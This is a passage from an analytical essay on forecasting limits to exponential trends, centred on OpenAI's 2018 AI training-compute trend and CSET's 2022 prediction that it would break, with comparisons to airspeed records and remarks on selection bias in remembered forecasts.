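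Alexander attributes the record partly to ramjet engines, which he says reach their limit at about that speed. But the X-15, a rocket plane launched from under a bomber, flew at about 7,270 km/h in 1967, so engineers knew how to go much faster. Hardly anyone had a reason to pay for it. Satellites and missiles took over much of the work of fast military aircraft, and Concorde never attracted enough customers to justify a successor. In 1945 the record was 976 km/h. Extending the growth rate from 1945 to 1976 for another 50 years would have given about 28,000 km/h for 2026, the speed of a satellite in low orbit. An engineer in 1976 could have explained why each further gain would be expensive, but predicting the plateau also required judging what governments and airlines would buy.

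### The compute trend of 2018

The compute used to train AI systems followed a trend that later broke. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimated the training compute of well-known systems by counting the operations in each model, or by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, running time and likely utilisation. The compute in the largest runs grew 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image classifier trained on two gaming GPUs in 2012, and the Go program AlphaGo Zero in 2017, doubling every 3.4 months, or growing about 11.5× a year.

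OpenAI acknowledged that cost and physics would eventually end this growth. But it thought the trend could last several more years, because the hardware for the largest runs cost only a few million dollars, while the world spent a trillion dollars a year on hardware. OpenAI said it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop soon.

The trend stopped almost immediately. *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, a later forum post, found that the largest runs had grown by less than one doubling between 2018 and 2021, while the old rate implied about ten. OpenAI had shown that developers could afford to continue the trend, but it had little evidence that they would.

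### CSET's forecast and what followed

In January 2022, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published the most detailed argument that the trend could not last, *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022). Lohn and Musser measured training in petaFLOPS-days (10¹⁵ operations a second for a day), each of which cost about $450 at Google's advertised prices. The old trend implied a training run of just over a million petaFLOPS-days by the end of 2021, at a cost of more than $450 million. They also calculated when the cost of a run on that trend would pass the cost of some famous projects.

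| Cost of one training run on the old trend | Date |
|---|---|
| $3.5 billion, the cost of the National Ignition Facility, a US fusion laboratory | October 2022 |
| $13.25 billion, the cost of finding the Higgs boson | May 2023 |
| 2.2% of US GDP, a year of the Apollo programme | October 2024 |
| All of US GDP | June 2026 |

They concluded that the trend would break within two to three years at the latest, if it had not already. Even if cheaper chips doubled the computation a dollar buys every two years, the last date would only move to May 2027.

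Calculations based on chip supply led to a similar conclusion. By the end of 2025, a single training run on the old trend would need every GPU in every data centre for three years. Lohn and Musser estimated that about 35 million AI chips reached data centres each year, which they admitted was probably much too high. But training compute on the trend grew more than tenfold a year, so even a tenfold error would shift the date by less than a year.

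They were right about the rate. Extended to July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4, the old trend gives

1 million × 2^(42/3.4) ≈ 5 billion petaFLOPS-days

Grok 4 used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or about 5.8 million petaFLOPS-days, roughly a thousandth of the figure on the trend line. The forecast of a slowdown was less impressive than this gap makes it look, because growth had already fallen below the trend. Lohn and Musser suspected this because GPT-3 had used 3,640 petaFLOPS-days in 2020, compared with 20,000 on the trend line.

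Growth then resumed at a lower rate. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train the top language models has increased about 10,000-fold since 2020, at 5× a year. The doubling time rose from 3.4 months to 5.2, so the exponential growth rate fell by about a third. Money didn't run out either. America's largest technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). This is about 2% of US GDP, close to Apollo's share, although it pays for training many models and serving their users rather than for a single training run. *Measuring the AI Economy* estimates that US spending on AI compute grew more than 140% a year in 2024 and 2025, and that raw computing capacity grew more than 200% a year.

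### Why the slowdown mattered so little

Lohn and Musser wrongly predicted that slower compute growth would turn researchers away from using more compute, the dominant strategy of the previous decade, and towards efficient methods and specific applications. Their example was AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and needed only a few weeks on 16 of Google's chips. They suggested that GPT-4 was slow to arrive because OpenAI had switched to adapting GPT-3 for products such as its coding tool Codex. But OpenAI trained GPT-4 that same year, on the roughly 24,000 chips that Nesov used as his starting point.

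Their engineering and hardware arguments also failed. They wrote that communication between chips was arguably the main obstacle to larger models, and that some experts doubted whether developers could split the work much further. One of the largest training systems at the time had 4,480 GPUs, and Astra's cluster had more than 20 times as many chips. They also thought the gains from less precise arithmetic were nearly exhausted, four years before Dettmers made the same argument. Epoch AI finds that the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown 49% a year since 2023. It was almost flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

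Better algorithms made up for much of the lost growth. Lohn and Musser doubted that they could, because the compute needed to match AlexNet had fallen only 25-fold in six years, or 1.7× a year. But later estimates for language models are much higher, and even the cautious figure is 3× a year. Effective compute therefore grew by about

11.5 × 1.7 ≈ 20× a year

on the old trend, compared with about 15× a year afterwards. The first figure uses image classifiers and the second language models, so the comparison is rough. Still, it suggests that effective compute slowed much less than physical compute did.

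Their emphasis on efficiency looks better supported than it did a year ago. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examine OpenAI's figures for how well 13 of its models predict text they did not see in training. The average error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. The test is narrow, because the text comes from OpenAI's own code. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, Anthropic also disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, a fifth of Grok 4's total. Nesov replies there that the largest Claude models probably used more.

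CSET's policy advice treated talent and compute as alternatives, recommending investment in talented researchers rather than simply outspending rivals on compute. Efficiency has turned out to matter a great deal, but the leading developers spent money on both talent and compute, and the companies that improved efficiency had enormous computing budgets for experiments.

### How these cases came to be famous

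These cases don't show how often predicted limits hold, because people remember the striking ones. Alexander calls the solar and birth-rate projections part of a "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame", which is not a random sample of forecasts. Suppose forecasters predict a levelling-off 100 times and are right 80 times. If people remember half of the failures but only one in 20 of the successes, they will remember ten failures and four successes. Predictions of limits will then seem to fail 71% of the time, when the real rate is 20%.

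The same lists count some mistakes many times. Fifteen yearly outlooks with the same flat line, drawn for the same reason, are closer to one error than to 15. Trends that last are also overrepresented, since people stop discussing a trend once it breaks. OpenAI's trend is unusual because a well-known company published it just before it ended. Clock speed and airspeed aren't representative either, because writers choose them as the clearest examples of a plateau.

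A fairer test would score every forecast from one source. The closest example is a study of every edition of the IEA's *World Energy Outlook* from 1993 to 2022, which pv magazine reported in 2025. The IEA's projections of total energy demand, which is large and changes slowly, were mostly accurate, but its projections for solar and wind, which were small and growing fast, were far too low. Data centres are also a small, fast-growing part of electricity demand, so the IEA's record on total demand gives little reason to trust its forecast for them.

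### What the good calls had in common

The best forecasts of limits gave a mechanism, a number and a date. Gelsinger's warning and CSET's cost calculation had all three. The solar projections had numbers and dates but no good explanation of what would stop the growth. The sigmoid that Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's data also lacked a good explanation, and it failed within two weeks. Dettmers named a mechanism and a date but didn't count the resources that were supposed to run out.

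A forecast of a limit can specify a mechanism and a number and still fail if engineers can change the design, as the 1972 transistor limit showed. CSET's calculation was safer because it compared the trend with US GDP, which could not grow tenfold in a few years. The trend was also so fast, at 11.5× a year, that misjudging the ceiling by a factor of ten would move the date by only 11 months. The same error moves the date by 17 months at today's 5× a year, and by two and a half years at the 2.5× growth of AI chip sales. Forecasts of when AI will reach its present limits are therefore less precise than CSET's was, even when they are equally careful.

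The accurate forecasts also predicted only the quantity that the mechanism governed. Heat stopped clock speeds from rising, but anyone who concluded that computers would stop improving was wrong. CSET made a mistake of this kind about AI, and so did Brian, a forum writer who argued soon after GPT-4's release that progress was "slowing down or close to slowing down". He was right that engineers can make some improvements, such as hand-written code for GPUs, only once. But he gave no rate for the slowdown, and he advised economists to assume that AI's abilities would stay fairly close to what they were then. His most precise forecast, a chance of less than 5% that AGI arrives by 2043, will take many years to check.

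Epoch AI has forecast that training runs will reach their economic limit of about nine months around 2027. This forecast is a better example to follow because it covers only when runs will stop getting longer, not whether compute will keep growing.
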